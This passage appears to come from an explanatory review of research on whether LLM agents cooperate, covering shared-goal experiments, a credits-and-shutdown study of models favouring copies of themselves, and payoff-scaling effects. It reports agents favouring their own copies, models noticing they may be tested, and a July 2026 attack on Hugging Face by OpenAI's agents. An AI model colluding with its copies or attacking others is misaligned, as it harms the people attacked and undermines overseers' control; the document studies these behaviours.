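The result for o3-mini is harder to interpret. It answered about 95 per cent of requests in the ordinary game, but reached only 17 per cent when a program made the requests. The researchers count this as a failure to cooperate, though the model may also have struggled with the larger number of requests.

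The explicit instructions told agents to request what they needed, send what others requested and submit finished work at once. These instructions helped GPT-5-mini most, doubling its output. The bonus paid an agent $1,000 for each piece it shared, a tenth of what a completed task was worth. This almost tripled o3's output, but only to about half the maximum. A third remedy, hiding how much the other agents had earned, helped most of the models, but Claude Sonnet 4's output fell by 15 per cent, perhaps because it had used that information to coordinate.

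The researchers instructed every agent here to pursue the same goal, so the experiment tests whether agents follow a shared goal, not whether agents with unrelated goals would come to share one. Some capable models didn't follow the goal reliably even when helping required no sacrifice. It is therefore risky to assume that an agent will serve a common goal because it is generally capable, even if it was explicitly given that goal.

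### Wanting to cooperate and being able to

*Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (Perrault and Wilder, 2026) distinguishes two reasons a model may fail to cooperate. It may not want to, or it may lack the means. An agent may want to cooperate because it cares about its partner or because their goals overlap. It may also need a way to communicate, a reputation system or a way to make binding promises.

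The distinction matters because agents with different motives can behave alike. A model might help a copy of itself because it cares about the copy, or only because they have the same goal. In the first case it should keep helping when their interests conflict, while in the second it should stop once their goals differ. In the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, many copies of one model worked together on one task. Such cases don't test the claim, because the copies may have shared a goal from the start.

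Perrault and Wilder tried to separate these motives by changing one condition at a time. They told models that each had to earn credits to pay its own running costs, and would shut down if its balance fell below zero. The models then chose between work assignments that paid different amounts to themselves and another model. The researchers varied how they described the other model and whether future partners would learn about the choice.

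GPT-5.6 Sol usually gave more credits to others when future partners would know about it, which suggests that it cared about its reputation. But it also treated some partners differently for no practical reason. It was often willing to shut down to get 10,000 extra credits for a copy that the researchers called its "continuation", but almost never when they called an identical copy a "fork". Since the name didn't change what the copy could do in return, Perrault and Wilder infer that the model cared more about a partner it considered close to itself.

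GLM 5.3 showed a similar mixture of motives. Claude Fable 5.1 valued most other models' credits as highly as its own, and publicity made little difference. But its concern for others depended partly on how they used their resources, as it was more willing to let a partner shut down if that partner spent spare credits on video games.

In another condition, the researchers told all three models that the test would be repeated many times and that each model would be judged by its average earnings. An agent that could predict its copies' choices might then do better by cooperating with them. Claude Fable 5.1 favoured its copies, while the other two models became more selfish.

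These choices reflect both stated rewards and dispositions from training. The researchers gave one partner an unusual interest, but they didn't compare more and less intelligent agents with fixed, unrelated goals. They also warn that the results may not carry over to other settings. Changing the task description could greatly change a model's behaviour, and GLM 5.3 mentioned in 19 per cent of the ordinary trials that the situation might be a test or artificial.

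Models also may not want the points researchers offer them. Multiplying all the payoffs in a game by 10 doesn't change which option is best for an agent that wants points. Yet in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026), changing only the size of the payoffs substantially changed how often models cooperated, and the language of the prompt affected the result.

The researchers also told models to act as selfish or cooperative characters. When no payoff was greater than 1, all five models cooperated more as the selfish character. With larger payoffs, Claude and Gemini cooperated more as the cooperative character. Neither the payoffs nor the instructions reliably determined the models' preferences, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of intelligence on agents with known goals.

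Perrault and Wilder suggest that researchers could train models to want a made-up currency, instead of asking them to act as if they did. This would test more directly whether preferences decide when cooperation benefits everyone. One model could learn to want red tokens and another to want blue ones. In one version of the game, each would start with tokens that only the other wanted. In another, every token one model gained would destroy one that the other wanted. Researchers could then repeat both versions with more capable models, after checking that the extra training hadn't changed what they wanted. If preferences do decide when cooperation benefits everyone, greater ability might help the models trade in the first version, but it shouldn't produce a deal that benefits both in the second.
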